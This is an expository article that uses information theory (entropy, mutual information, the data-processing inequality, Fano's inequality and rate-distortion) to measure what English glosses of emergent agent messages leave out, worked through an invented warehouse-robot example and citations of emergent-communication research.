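# Measuring information lost when agent messages are rendered in natural language

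## Agent messages, their English glosses and what can go missing

Artificial agents that learn to communicate with each other often use symbols or vectors that no person can read. To understand these messages, researchers translate them into English. Such a translation, called a *gloss*, can be true and fluent but still leave out distinctions that the agents rely on, and someone who reads only the gloss cannot tell. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, provides units for measuring this loss.

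The problem comes from the study of emergent communication, also called emergent language. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 181 publications, defines an emergent language as a form of communication that artificial agents develop by interacting, without anyone programming it beforehand.

### How agents arrive at a code nobody wrote

The field's most common experiment is the reference game, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. A speaker sees a target and sends a message to a listener, who must pick out the target from several candidates using only that message. Both succeed only if the listener chooses correctly.

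Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, ran the game on photographs of 463 everyday things such as cats, apples and cars. Each round went as follows:

1. A program drew two pictures and marked one as the target.
2. The speaker, a small neural network, received both pictures, knew which was the target, and emitted one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100.
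3. The listener, a second network, received the symbol and the two pictures in random order, and pointed at one.
4. If it pointed at the target, both networks earned a reward of 1, and otherwise 0.

A learning rule then made rewarded choices more probable, and the networks got no other training. At first the symbols mean nothing, so the speaker picks them more or less at random and the listener guesses. By chance, some symbol goes with some kind of picture slightly more often in rewarded rounds. The rule makes both networks more likely to repeat that pairing, so it is rewarded more often and strengthened further until it is stable. After training, the speaker-listener pairs won 99 or 100 percent of their games.

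The reward doesn't favour any particular symbol for a given job, so swapping two symbols in both networks leaves every score unchanged. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) restates Lewis's point that a signal has no meaning beyond the habit of use that speaker and listener have come to share. Separately trained pairs seem to develop different habits. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) trained agents repeatedly from different random starting points and translated the resulting codes. How well a given picture's message translated in one run barely predicted how well it translated in another. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that a dictionary compiled for one pair will be useless for the next.

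The reward shapes which distinctions the code carries. In the photograph game, one speaker design used just 2 of its 100 symbols and still won 99 percent of the time. With only two pictures to tell apart, a coarse split was enough, and the symbols roughly separated living from non-living things. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, conclude that agents develop a code sufficient for the task, and that hoping for more is wishful thinking. They describe a follow-up in which agents trained on photographs then played with blobs of random noise and did nearly as well. Those symbols can hardly have stood for concepts like "dog", and probably carried comparisons of shallow visual properties.

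The wrong candidates, or distractors, matter for the same reason. A message needs more detail to distinguish a giraffe from another giraffe than from a fire hydrant. In Levy and colleagues' experiments, the listener succeeded 80 percent of the time when the nine distractors were drawn at random and 71 percent when they came from the target's own category. Oddly, the harder game produced the code with the smallest working vocabulary. The researchers guess that the agents had switched to low-level features such as camera angle, background and object size, which a person would not normally mention when describing a giraffe.

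Messages can be discrete or continuous. A discrete message is a single symbol or a string of symbols. In one code that Lazaridou and Baroni describe, the string for pizza was 5261 2250 5211, in which the first number corresponded to food, the second to baked food and the third to pizzas. A continuous message is a vector, or list of numbers, that one agent passes to another. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) trained two simulated cars that could not see each other to cross an intersection by exchanging vectors of 64 numbers. Nobody could tell by looking at the numbers whether the cars were reporting their coordinates at every step or only signalling when they entered and left the crossing.

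An *activation* is a vector of numbers inside a large language model at one layer and one position. A *latent message* is an internal vector or cache that one language model passes to another in place of text. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that a vector channel in effect fuses two networks into one larger network, with the message as one of its internal layers. Translating a latent message is therefore much the same problem as translating an activation.

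Language models that write to each other in text begin with English, but they do not always stay there. Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *GlossoGen*, gave one model the symptoms of an invented alien patient and another the table of remedies, so that neither could treat the patient alone, and charged them for every character they sent. With a budget of 2,000 characters they kept to English. With 150 characters, and a chance to discuss their conventions between rounds, they drifted into terse codes that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe as incomprehensible to humans. The average perplexity of the messages, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model trained on English, rose from about 320 to 1,700. (Ordinary abbreviation would raise perplexity too, so the figure shows distance from normal English and not unreadability as such.)

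### Who writes the gloss

Sometimes a person writes the gloss. Researchers chose the label "living against non-living" by looking at which pictures the agents used each symbol for and naming what those pictures had in common. Lazaridou and Baroni liken this work to linguistic fieldwork among an alien race, where the fieldworker does not know where one word ends and the next begins, or whether a symbol is used the same way in different contexts.

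A dictionary can also supply the gloss. Andreas and colleagues collected words and phrases from people describing the same colours and birds or playing the same driving game. They then matched each vector to the phrase that would leave a listener with the most similar *belief*, meaning the probabilities the listener assigns to the situations the speaker might be in.

The third kind of author is a trained translator. Levy and colleagues adapted a machine translation method that needs no matched sentences, and applied it to a set of recorded messages and a separate set of English picture captions. For activations, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One copy writes an English description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation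 from that description. The training rewards a close match between the rebuilt activation and the original.

A translator between two human languages can learn from parallel texts, which give the same content in both, and a bilingual reader can check the result. All these methods have to work without parallel texts or bilingual readers for English and a learned code. Recording a person and an agent in the same situation does not produce a parallel text because, as Andreas and colleagues note, the two utterances are not guaranteed to serve the same function. For example, the person may have named a colour while the agent signalled a size.

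Levy and colleagues scored each translation against five captions that people had written for the photograph, and kept the best match. But a caption gives a person's account of the picture, which may differ from what the agent's message conveyed. If the message was about camera angle, a perfect translation would score badly, while a translator that produced a likely caption regardless of the message's content would score well.

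### A scout robot with eight signals

In an invented example, a scout robot drives ahead through a warehouse and reports three yes-or-no facts to a carrier robot: whether the aisle is blocked, whether the load to be fetched is heavy, and whether the scout's own battery is low. The two robots have learned a code with one signal for each of the eight possible combinations, and someone has written an English gloss for every signal.

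| Signal | Aisle | Load | Battery | Gloss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blocked | heavy | low | "Aisle blocked, load heavy" |
| 2 | blocked | heavy | fine | "Aisle blocked, load heavy" |
| 3 | blocked | light | low | "Aisle blocked, load light" |
| 4 | blocked | light | fine | "Aisle blocked, load light" |
| 5 | clear | heavy | low | "Aisle clear, load heavy" |
| 6 | clear | heavy | fine | "Aisle clear, load heavy" |
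| 7 | clear | light | low | "Aisle clear, load light" |
| 8 | clear | light | fine | "Aisle clear, load light" |

We call the combination of facts the *state*, the signal the *message*, and whoever infers the state from a message or a gloss the *listener*. We assume the eight states are equally likely.

This scale is close to that of real experiments. The game in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (2019) has 32 objects, each with one of eight colours and one of four shapes, and the speaker describes each object with two symbols from a vocabulary of eight.

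Every gloss in the table is true. A supervisor could follow the scout, compare each gloss with the aisle and the load, and find no error. But signals 1 and 2 have the same gloss, so the supervisor cannot tell them apart as the carrier can. If the carrier fetches a charger whenever the scout's battery is low, the supervisor will see the carrier head for the charging dock on some trips and not on others, after reading the same English sentence each time.

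### Omission, addition and misstatement

Leaving out the battery is an *omission*, which means that the gloss lacks something the message conveys. Levy and colleagues' translations of real codes also had omissions, usually capturing the main object or theme of a picture but losing the fine detail.

An *addition* is the reverse. Suppose the gloss for signal 1 read "Aisle blocked by a fallen pallet, load heavy". The scout sends signal 1 no matter what is blocking the aisle, so the translator added the pallet. Even if a pallet is there, the signal gave no grounds for mentioning it. One of Levy and colleagues' translations described a picture reasonably and then added "and a mouse", though the picture showed no mouse. They attribute this to the translator having learned from captions within a narrow range of lengths, which led it to add words to reach a typical length.

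In a *misstatement* the gloss contradicts the message, as "Aisle clear, load heavy" would for signal 1. Denamganaï creates false descriptions of this sort to test readers, for example by putting "copyright" where a conversation was about trademarks. In practice, a misstatement can be hard to distinguish from an addition. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their translator, given text about a historical dynasty, may get the theme right but falsely claim that the text mentions a particular king.

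A good gloss is complete and precise. *Completeness* is the degree to which it conveys everything the message conveys, and *precision* is the degree to which it conveys only that. Omissions reduce completeness, additions reduce precision, and misstatements reduce both because they replace a fact with a false claim.

A description can be true and still carry no information. Denamganaï gives the example of "the model is processing text", which is true of every activation in a language model and so doesn't distinguish one from another. A translator rewarded only for avoiding false statements could earn full reward by writing that sentence every time.

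### Measuring uncertainty with guessing games

Measuring how incomplete a gloss is requires a unit for what the reader does not know. A dispatcher who has heard nothing from the scout could identify which of eight possible states is the actual one by asking three yes-or-no questions. "Is the aisle blocked?" leaves four possibilities, the second question leaves two, and the third leaves one. The dispatcher's uncertainty is therefore three *bits*, one for each question.

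*Entropy* is the general form of this count. For *k* equally likely cases it is the base-2 logarithm of *k*, which for eight is 3, and as Witten (2018), in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, shows, this is the most that *k* cases can have. When some cases are likelier than others, there is less to find out. If a state *x* has probability *p*(*x*), the entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

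Suppose that in a different warehouse the battery is low on only one trip in eight. The entropy of the battery fact is then 1/8 × 3 + 7/8 × 0.19, or about 0.54 bits, compared with one bit when low and fine are equally likely. This figure is an average over many reports, so a thousand battery reports would compress into about 540 yes-or-no digits.

Now change the game. Back with eight equally likely states, a colleague gives the dispatcher a clue before the questions begin. *Conditional entropy* is the uncertainty that remains after the clue, averaged over the clues that might come:

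$$H(X\mid Y) = \sum_y p(y)\,H(X\mid Y=y).$$

If the clue is whether the aisle is blocked, four states remain either way, and the conditional entropy is 2 bits. Suppose the colleague instead reveals only whether all three things are wrong at once. The answer is yes one time in eight, which leaves no uncertainty, and no seven times in eight, which leaves seven states, or 2.81 bits. The conditional entropy is the average, 7/8 × 2.81, or 2.46 bits. Witten illustrates conditional entropy with a noisy telephone line from Alice to Bob, where it is the information in Alice's message that Bob still lacks after listening.

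*Mutual information* is what the clue was worth, the uncertainty before it minus the average uncertainty after it:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y).$$

The aisle clue gives 3 − 2 = 1 bit. The clue about everything being wrong gives 3 − 2.46 = 0.54 bits on average, although a yes answer, which is rare, settles all three.

A message and its gloss both carry information about the state. The loss in translation is the information about the state that someone who already has the gloss could still gain from the message. This quantity is called the *residual information* and written *I*(*X*;*M*|*G*), where *X* is the state, *M* is the message and *G* is the gloss.

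### Loss about what, and for whom

That number depends on two choices, and the first is the list of states. If the supervisor's list has only the aisle and the load in it, the scout's glosses are complete, but adding the battery makes them incomplete. The probabilities of the states also matter. In a warehouse where the battery never runs low, leaving it out loses nothing. People draw up the list in advance, usually from things they have words for, so it can omit something the messages encode. Had Levy and colleagues listed only the animals and objects in their pictures, a code built on camera angle would have seemed to carry almost no information, and a gloss that ignored camera angle would have seemed complete.

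The second choice is which listener to measure information for. The carrier gets three bits from signal 1, while a visitor who has never seen the code gets none. Readers of a gloss also differ in what they learn from it. One who knows that the scout has been out for nine hours may infer the battery's state from a sentence that does not mention it.

Lazaridou and colleagues came close to testing this directly. In a later version of their game, the speaker alternated between playing and learning the English names of objects, so that each symbol had a word attached to it. They then collected 298 pairs of pictures on which the trained listener had chosen correctly, and showed people the same pairs with the word in place of the symbol. People picked the right picture 68 percent of the time, where chance would give 50. Results varied considerably between pairs. For a picture of open sea the word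 was "dolphin", which is wrong as a description, but all ten people who saw it chose the sea.

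## Loss as the uncertainty that remains after the gloss

The scout's glosses leave out one yes-or-no fact, so a sensible measure of the loss should come to one bit. A supervisor could calculate the loss by subtracting what the gloss conveys about the state from what the message conveys, or by computing the residual information, $I(X;M\mid G)$, directly. The two results agree whenever the translator works from the message alone, but they can differ widely when the translator has also seen the scene.

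### Why translation alone cannot add information

Suppose the translator sees the message *M* and nothing else. The gloss *G* may still depend on luck, since a language model that samples its words can gloss the same message differently each time. The only requirement is that the probability of each gloss depends on the message alone. Someone who knows the message then learns nothing further about the state *X* from the gloss:

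$$H(X\mid M,G)=H(X\mid M).$$

Information theorists call this arrangement a Markov chain and write it as $X\to M\to G$. *The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models* (2019) makes explicit that it covers random translators as well as fixed ones.

The residual information is the uncertainty that remains after the gloss, minus the uncertainty that remains after the gloss and the message together:

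$$I(X;M\mid G)=H(X\mid G)-H(X\mid M,G).$$

Now take a reader who will end up with both, and count the total gain in two orders. If the gloss comes first, the total splits into what the gloss conveys and what the message then adds:

$$I(X;M,G)=\big[H(X)-H(X\mid G)\big]+\big[H(X\mid G)-H(X\mid M,G)\big]=I(X;G)+I(X;M\mid G).$$

If the message comes first, the same total is $I(X;M)+I(X;G\mid M)$. This is the chain rule for mutual information. Its last term is $H(X\mid M)-H(X\mid M,G)$, which is zero by the first equation. Setting the two totals equal gives

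$$I(X;M)-I(X;G)=I(X;M\mid G),$$

which Xu and Zheng (2025), in *Separable Computation of Information Measures*, state as a lemma. On the left-hand side $H(X)$ cancels, so the loss also equals $H(X\mid G)-H(X\mid M)$.

It remains to show that the loss is never negative. Witten does this by comparing the real joint probabilities with those of two unrelated variables. A short version uses the fact that $\ln t\le t-1$ for every positive *t*. Summing over the pairs that can occur,

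$$-I(X;M)\ln 2=\sum_{x,m}p(x,m)\ln\frac{p(x)\,p(m)}{p(x,m)}\le\sum_{x,m}\big[p(x)\,p(m)-p(x,m)\big]\le 0.$$

So mutual information is at least zero. The same argument works within each group of reports that share a gloss, and $I(X;M\mid G)$ is the average over those groups, so it is at least zero too. Hence $I(X;G)\le I(X;M)$. This is the *data-processing inequality*, which means that a translator who has only the message cannot produce a gloss that conveys more about the state than the message did.

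The loss is zero exactly when all messages that share a gloss give the same probabilities over the states. The inequality permits zero loss, but English may not have enough phrases to achieve it.

In the scout example, the dispatcher starts with 3 bits of uncertainty. A signal removes all of it, while a gloss leaves two equally likely states, or 1 bit. The signal therefore conveys 3 bits and the gloss conveys 2, so the translation loses 1 bit.

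Subtracting $H(X\mid M)$ matters when the code is unreliable. Suppose the scout sends the signal for the wrong battery level on 11 trips in 100. The carrier then has about half a bit of uncertainty about the battery. A reader of the gloss still has 1 bit of uncertainty, so the loss is now only about half a bit. No translator could have kept the other half bit, because it was never in the message.

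None of these quantities depends on what the English words mean. If a translator swapped "blocked" and "clear" in every gloss, every sentence would be false, but $I(X;G)$ would still be 2 bits, because a reader who knew about the swap could undo it. The formula measures what a reader could infer if they knew how the glosses correspond to the states. An ordinary reader of English may infer something else, and detecting that error requires comparing what listeners come to believe.

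### Synonyms, and the difference between state loss and code loss

A simpler candidate for measuring loss is $H(M\mid G)$, the uncertainty about which message the scout sent, given the gloss. With eight signals it gives the same answer, 1 bit, because each gloss fits two signals.

Suppose the scout has two interchangeable signals for every state, 1a and 1b for the first, 2a and 2b for the second, and so on. The scout tosses a coin to choose between them, and the translator gives both the same gloss. "Aisle blocked, load heavy" now fits 1a, 1b, 2a and 2b, so $H(M\mid G)$ is 2 bits. But the reader still lacks only the information about the battery, so the loss about the state is still 1 bit.

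Mutual information is symmetric, so $I(X;M\mid G)$ also equals $H(M\mid G)-H(M\mid X,G)$. Rearranged, this shows where the extra bit comes from:

$$H(M\mid G)=I(X;M\mid G)+H(M\mid X,G).$$

Here the equation is 2 = 1 + 1. The last term is the uncertainty about the signal for someone who knows both the gloss and the state, which comes only from the coin toss. $H(M\mid G)$ is the *code loss* and $I(X;M\mid G)$ is the *state loss*. A gloss that merges only true synonyms has code loss but no state loss. Xu and Zheng give the general reason, which is that replacing a variable with a summary does not change its mutual information with another variable, provided the summary keeps all the information about that other variable.

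Learned codes do contain synonyms. Ohmer, Duda and Bruni (2022), in *Emergence of hierarchical reference systems in multi-agent communication*, trained agents on a game in which the speaker sees an object and is told which of its attributes matter. The speaker may have to convey "red dotted circle" or only "circle". There were far more possible messages than concepts, and the agents sometimes used several messages for one concept, mostly an abstract one like "circle". They did not use one message for several concepts. Code loss would penalise a translator for rendering every message that means "circle" as "circle".

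The two measures agree if the sender always sends the same message in the same state, because the last term of the equation is then zero. Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2020) study such senders in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*. After training, their sender always picks its top-scoring symbol, so the entropy of its messages equals the mutual information between messages and inputs.

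That holds only if the state includes the sender's whole input. Suppose that, rather than choosing between 1a and 1b at random, the scout sends the "a" signal when it is alone and the "b" signal when a person is nearby, which happens half the time. If the list of states covers only the aisle, the load and the battery, the two signals look like synonyms and the state loss is 1 bit. If the list also includes whether a person is nearby, the state loss is 2 bits.

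Code loss has a use here. For any set of facts *Z* that somebody might think of later,

$$I(Z;M\mid G)=H(M\mid G)-H(M\mid Z,G)\le H(M\mid G),$$

so the code loss is a ceiling on what the gloss could have lost about anything. A dispatcher who wants to know about the warehouse needs the state loss. An engineer who wants to reconstruct the exact signal and replay it to the carrier needs the code loss, and so does an investigator who suspects that apparent synonyms carry something nobody has listed. If the code loss is zero, the investigator can stop looking. If it is high, there may be a hidden distinction or there may only be coin tosses.

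For vectors, the ceiling is usually too high to be useful. A message of 64 numbers, stored at 32 bits each, could take up to 2,048 bits to specify exactly, and many of those bits may only encode variation in the last digits that no listener uses.

### When the translator also sees the scene

The introduction *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) states that the data-processing inequality holds "in the absence of additional information sources". A person who glosses a message while looking at the scene has such a source, as does a language model that receives a vector together with the conversation it came from. A dictionary has no such source, even if its compiler studied thousands of scenes, because its entry for a message does not change with the current scene.

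Suppose the scout knows a fourth fact, whether the floor is wet, but has no signal for it. There are now 16 equally likely states, or 4 bits. The translator sees the floor on a ceiling camera and writes "Aisle blocked, load heavy, floor wet". The signals and the glosses each convey 3 bits, so subtracting one from the other gives a loss of zero, even though the gloss omits the battery. The added bit about the floor offsets the lost bit about the battery.

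The chain rule shows what went wrong. *The Design of Global Correlation Quantifiers and Continuous Notions of Statistical Sufficiency* (2019) writes it out in both orders and then drops one term, which is zero for a translator who sees only the message. With that term kept in, the result is

$$I(X;M)-I(X;G)=I(X;M\mid G)-I(X;G\mid M).$$

The left side is the difference between the totals. The right side is the omission, which is what the message would add to the gloss, minus the addition, which is what the gloss would add to the message. In the warehouse each is 1 bit, so they cancel. A translator who both read the whole code and watched the camera would produce glosses that convey 4 bits, for an apparent loss of minus 1 bit. The gloss still cannot convey more than the message and the context together, a bound that Scarlett and Cevher (2019) give in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality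 with Applications in Statistical Estimation*.

One remedy is to compute the two terms on the right separately. Another is to measure everything from the standpoint of someone who already has the context *C*. Scarlett and Cevher also state the inequality in this form, $I(X;G\mid C)\le I(X;M\mid C)$. For a person watching the same camera, a signal carries 3 bits and a gloss only 2, because the person already knows the floor is wet, so the loss is again 1 bit.

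Loss is harder to interpret when the context duplicates part of the message. Suppose the camera also shows a charge light on the scout, and the translator, who cannot read the battery part of the code, copies the battery level from the light. The glosses now cover the aisle, the load and the battery, and $I(X;M\mid G)$ is zero. They describe the state completely, but they are not evidence that anyone has deciphered the battery signal. Conditioning on the camera does not resolve this, because the battery signal adds no information for someone who can see the light. An experimenter would have to change the signal while keeping the light the same, and see whether the gloss changed.

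The addition term, $I(X;G\mid M)$, also registers only additions that carry information about the state. Levy and colleagues' translator, for example, had not seen the picture when it added "and a mouse". Given the message, such an addition is independent of the state, so the term stays at zero. Information measures can therefore detect when a translator has used information from the scene, but not when it has made something up.

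Receiving agents have context too, and senders learn to leave out what the receiver already has. In one of Kharitonov and colleagues' games, the sender sees an eight-digit binary number and the receiver sees its last *k* digits. The receiver must produce the whole number after receiving one symbol from a vocabulary of 1,024. The sender could transmit all 8 bits every time, but in successful runs it sent close to 8 − *k* with each of the three training methods tested. A perfect gloss of such a message would leave a human reader knowing less than the receiver, because the reader doesn't see the last *k* digits.

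When the receiver could see all eight digits, it did not need the messages, yet they still carried considerably more than zero bits. The experimenters then shuffled the messages so that each arrived with the wrong number, and the receiver did just as well as before, which showed that it was ignoring them. A gloss that dropped this information would have a positive state loss, but the loss would make no difference to either agent. The number of bits lost therefore does not by itself measure how much the agents relied on them.

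### Entropy scores in emergent-language research

Researchers who study learned codes have used these conditional entropies for some years, though usually to compare messages with features of the things described rather than with English. Peters and colleagues describe the commonly used pair. $H(M\mid F)$, the uncertainty about the message given the features *F*, is high when a code has many synonyms. $H(F\mid M)$, the uncertainty about the features given the message, is high when one message covers many cases.

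Ohmer and colleagues turn these into scores between 0 and 1:

$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{H(M\mid F)}{H(M)},\qquad \text{effectiveness}=1-\frac{H(F\mid M)}{H(F)}.$$

Effectiveness is the share of the uncertainty about the features that the message removes. (Peters and colleagues describe lower scores as the better ones, but the formulas work the other way round.) A third score, *normalised mutual information*, combines the two:

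$$NI=\frac{I(F;M)}{\tfrac12\,[H(F)+H(M)]}.$$

The same formulas apply to glosses, with *G* in place of *M*. For the scout's three facts they give:

| What goes with the state | Effectiveness | Consistency | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight signals | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sixteen signals, two per state | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| English glosses | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The sixteen signals lose no information about the state and the glosses lose a third of it, but their combined scores differ by only 0.06. This is because normalised mutual information falls when a code has synonyms as well as when it omits information, so effectiveness is more useful for judging a translation.

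In the game with "circle" and "red dotted circle", the combined score was between 0.90 and 0.95 on every data set. Effectiveness followed the same pattern across data sets as the agents' success, as expected, because a listener cannot pick out what the message does not identify. The agents did not need high consistency to succeed.

$H(M\mid F)$ is especially easy to misread on its own. A speaker that sends the same message whatever it sees has an $H(M\mid F)$ of zero, the best possible value, but conveys nothing. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) makes this point about message entropy for a given input, and adds that the measure does not account for how the other agent responds. The translator who writes "the model is processing text" every time would also score zero.

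All these scores treat a message as an indivisible label. *Emergent Communication of Generalizations* (2021) explicitly ignores the content of messages, gives each distinct one its own value, and computes entropies over those values. It also adjusts its mutual information for chance agreement, which matters because studies have to estimate the probabilities from samples. Treating messages as labels makes two strings that differ in one symbol as unlike as two that share none. Peters and colleagues count this as a notable limitation for more complex languages. If a gloss loses 1 bit out of a three-word message, the score doesn't show which word the translator failed to render.

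A total in bits also doesn't show which states the gloss has merged. The scout's glosses merge signals 1 and 2, which differ only in the battery. A different translator could merge signal 1 with 8, 2 with 7, 3 with 6 and 4 with 5. The gloss for the first pair might read "Either everything is wrong or nothing is". There are still four glosses with two states each, so they convey 2 bits and lose 1. But a reader cannot tell whether the aisle is blocked, whether the load is heavy or whether the battery is low.

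*Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (2024) addresses the corresponding problem for learned codes and examines the similarity between inputs that share a message. It cites Guo and colleagues' finding that mutual information is not enough to predict how well a code will transfer to new tasks.

Scoring each attribute separately helps identify what the glosses omit. The scout's actual glosses have an effectiveness of 1 for the aisle and the load, and 0 for the battery, which they leave out. The perverse glosses score 0 on all three attributes even though they convey 2 bits about the combination, so the total is worth computing too.

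Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Influence Between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, used such separate scores on a code for 64 objects, which varied in colour, size and shape, with four values of each. They had first trained the agents' vision so that objects of the same colour looked alike to some pairs of agents, and objects of the same size or shape looked alike to others. The messages then conveyed mostly the favoured attribute. Effectiveness averaged 0.87 for favoured attributes and 0.47 for the others, and the lower score means that the messages conveyed a little under 1 of the 2 bits available. Yet agents in all conditions chose correctly in 91 to 97 percent of test games, because a partial description was usually enough to pick one picture out of three, as in the photograph game. Someone who saw only the success rate could easily suppose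 that the messages described the objects fully, and would then expect a gloss to give more detail than the messages contained.

### From bits to wrong guesses

A loss in bits is hard to picture, and a supervisor may prefer to know how often a reader would get the state wrong. Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s, links the two. Suppose a reader guesses the state from the gloss and is wrong with probability $P_e$. If there are *k* possible states, then

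$$H(X\mid G)\le H_2(P_e)+P_e\log_2(k-1),$$

where $H_2(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability *p*.

Scarlett and Cevher explain the bound through two questions that someone who knows the guess could ask to determine the state. The first is whether the guess is right, which takes $H_2(P_e)$ bits on average to answer. If the guess is wrong, which happens a fraction $P_e$ of the time, the second is which of the remaining states, at most *k* − 1, is the true one, and answering it takes at most $\log_2(k-1)$ bits. The guess comes from the gloss alone, so by the data-processing inequality it leaves at least as much uncertainty as the gloss does, and the bound also applies to $H(X\mid G)$.

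For the scout, $H(X\mid G)$ is 1 bit and *k* is 8. The inequality then requires an error rate of at least 14 percent. The true rate is 50 percent, because each gloss leaves two equally likely states and the reader can only pick one. There is also a simplified form, common in textbooks, for equally likely states:

$$P_e\ge 1-\frac{I(X;G)+1}{\log_2 k}.$$

With 2 bits conveyed and eight states this gives 1 − 3/3, or zero, so it rules out nothing.

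The bound is this loose because it must hold for every way of losing 1 bit. A different set of glosses could each name a complete state and be right 86 percent of the time, with the errors spread evenly over the other seven states. These glosses would also leave about 1 bit of uncertainty, but their reader would be wrong only 14 percent of the time. The scout's glosses are never false, but each leaves the reader with two equally likely states.

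The error of the best possible guess also has upper bounds, and *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (2017) lists several. A simple one is half the conditional entropy in bits, which is 50 percent for 1 bit. So with eight states and 1 bit of remaining uncertainty, the best guess can be wrong anywhere from 14 to 50 percent of the time, and the scout's glosses are at the high end of that range.

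Someone who knows which states each gloss leaves open can get a much tighter bound by applying Fano's inequality to one gloss at a time. "Aisle blocked, load heavy" leaves two states, so *k* is 2 and the term $\log_2(k-1)$ is zero. The inequality then reduces to $H_2(P_e)\ge 1$, which is possible only if $P_e$ is one half. Scarlett and Cevher single out the two-way choice as the case that needs the full inequality, because the simplified form goes negative there.

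With thousands of states, the shortcuts in the simplified form make little difference. Very unequal probabilities are a bigger problem, because the term $P_e\log_2(k-1)$ treats every wrong state as a real possibility, and the bound can become too weak to use. The error rate is also a poor guide in that case, since a reader who always guesses the most common state will seldom be wrong but will miss every rare one.

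## How much loss the target language makes unavoidable

The scout's English glosses lose one bit, either because the translator was careless or because it had too few sentences to choose from. Comparing this loss with the smallest loss any translator could achieve with the same resources separates the two causes.

### A lower bound from counting the glosses

Suppose the supervisor's screen can show only *K* different glosses. The entropy of the gloss is then at most $\log_2 K$ bits, and a gloss cannot convey more about the message than its own entropy. Since $H(M\mid G)=H(M)-I(M;G)$, it follows that

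$$H(M\mid G)\ge H(M)-\log_2 K.$$

With eight equally likely signals and four glosses, the scout's minimum loss is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. The measured loss is also 1 bit, so no other use of four glosses would have lost less. If the translator sees only the message, the loss of information about the state has a similar lower bound, $I(X;M)-\log_2 K$. When the scout has two interchangeable signals for every state, four glosses must lose at least 2 bits about the signal and at least 1 bit about the state.

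The true minimum can be slightly higher than the bound. With three glosses the bound is 1.42 bits, but eight signals do not divide into three equal groups. The best split is three, three and two, which loses 1.44 bits.

This minimum is the *unavoidable loss*. The *avoidable loss* is the measured loss minus the minimum for the same inventory of glosses or the same length limit. Suppose an inattentive translator has the scout's four sentences but uses only two, "Aisle blocked, load heavy" for signals 1 to 4 and "Aisle clear, load heavy" for the rest. The loss is then 2 bits, 1 of which is avoidable.

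How much of the loss is unavoidable depends on the inventory of allowed sentences. Whoever chose those four sentences could have included one with the words "battery low". If the inventory is every English sentence of up to six words, the unavoidable loss is zero and the whole missing bit is avoidable. A figure for avoidable loss therefore means little without the inventory used to calculate it.

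The bound also assumes a reader who knows how the translator uses each gloss. Suppose the screen has room for only one of four phrases: "Aisle blocked", "Aisle clear", "Load heavy" or "Load light". The bound is still 1 bit, and a translator can reach it without ever displaying a false phrase:

| Aisle | Load | Phrase shown |
|---|---|---|
| blocked | heavy | "Aisle blocked" |
| blocked | light | "Load light" |
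| clear | light | "Aisle clear" |
| clear | heavy | "Load heavy" |

A reader who has learned this scheme is missing only the battery level, but one who takes "Load heavy" literally still has four possible states to distinguish, or 2 bits of uncertainty.

### Distinctions that have no word

English has no single word for a mother's mother. In a study of kinship terms cited by Kharitonov and colleagues, Charles Kemp and Terry Regier found that few languages have one, although most distinguish grandmothers from grandfathers. A translator limited to one English word must write "grandmother" and lose the side of the family. The two-word phrase "maternal grandmother" keeps that information, so the missing word only makes the translation longer.

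The linguist Roman Jakobson observed in 1959 that languages differ more in what they must convey than in what they may convey. To put "I hired a worker" into Russian, a translator has to indicate whether the worker was a man or a woman and whether the hiring was completed. If neither the original nor the context settles this, the translator has to guess. A full English sentence needs a tense. If a signal does not show whether an aisle is blocked now or was blocked earlier, the translator must pick one or use a fragment such as "Aisle blocked". In these cases the target language forces the translator to add information, whereas a missing word risks an omission.

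Paraphrase fails when the reader knows no words for the distinction. The agents that played with blobs of random noise probably compared visual textures that nobody has named. If a translator coined a term such as "type-4 texture" for each one, the formula would give a loss of zero, as it would if the gloss for signal 1 were "signal 1". But the reader would learn nothing until someone showed them examples of each texture. The inventory should therefore contain only phrases that the intended reader understands, and a coined term can be added once the reader has learned it.

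Some loss is unavoidable for continuous quantities, even when English has words for them. Suppose the scout reports the weight of the load as an exact number between 0 and 100 kilograms. No finite text can give every decimal place. The size of the error distinguishes a good approximation from a bad one, but conditional entropy does not, because it is infinite for an exact real number after any finite gloss.

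### Trading length against loss

*Rate-distortion theory*, which Claude Shannon developed, asks how few bits are enough to keep the average error below a chosen level. The user first picks a *distortion* measure *d*, which assigns a cost to reconstructing the state *x* as $\hat x$. The rate for an average distortion of at most *D* is then

$$R(D)=\min_{\mathbb{E}[d(X,\hat X)]\le D} I(X;\hat X),$$

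where the minimum is over all ways of reconstructing the state.

If all weights from 0 to 100 kilograms are equally likely, a reader with no gloss does best to guess 50, and is wrong by 25 kilograms on average. Two glosses, "under 50" and "50 or more", let the reader guess 25 or 75 and cut the average error to 12.5. Four glosses cut it to 6.25, and eight to about 3.1. Each extra bit halves the error without ever removing it. (Encoding many reports together can do slightly better than this, and the formula gives the limit for such schemes.)

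The distortion measure should reflect what the reader needs. If the reader only needs to know whether a load is within the carrier's 80-kilogram limit, the glosses "liftable" and "too heavy" have no distortion, even though they are poor estimates of weight.

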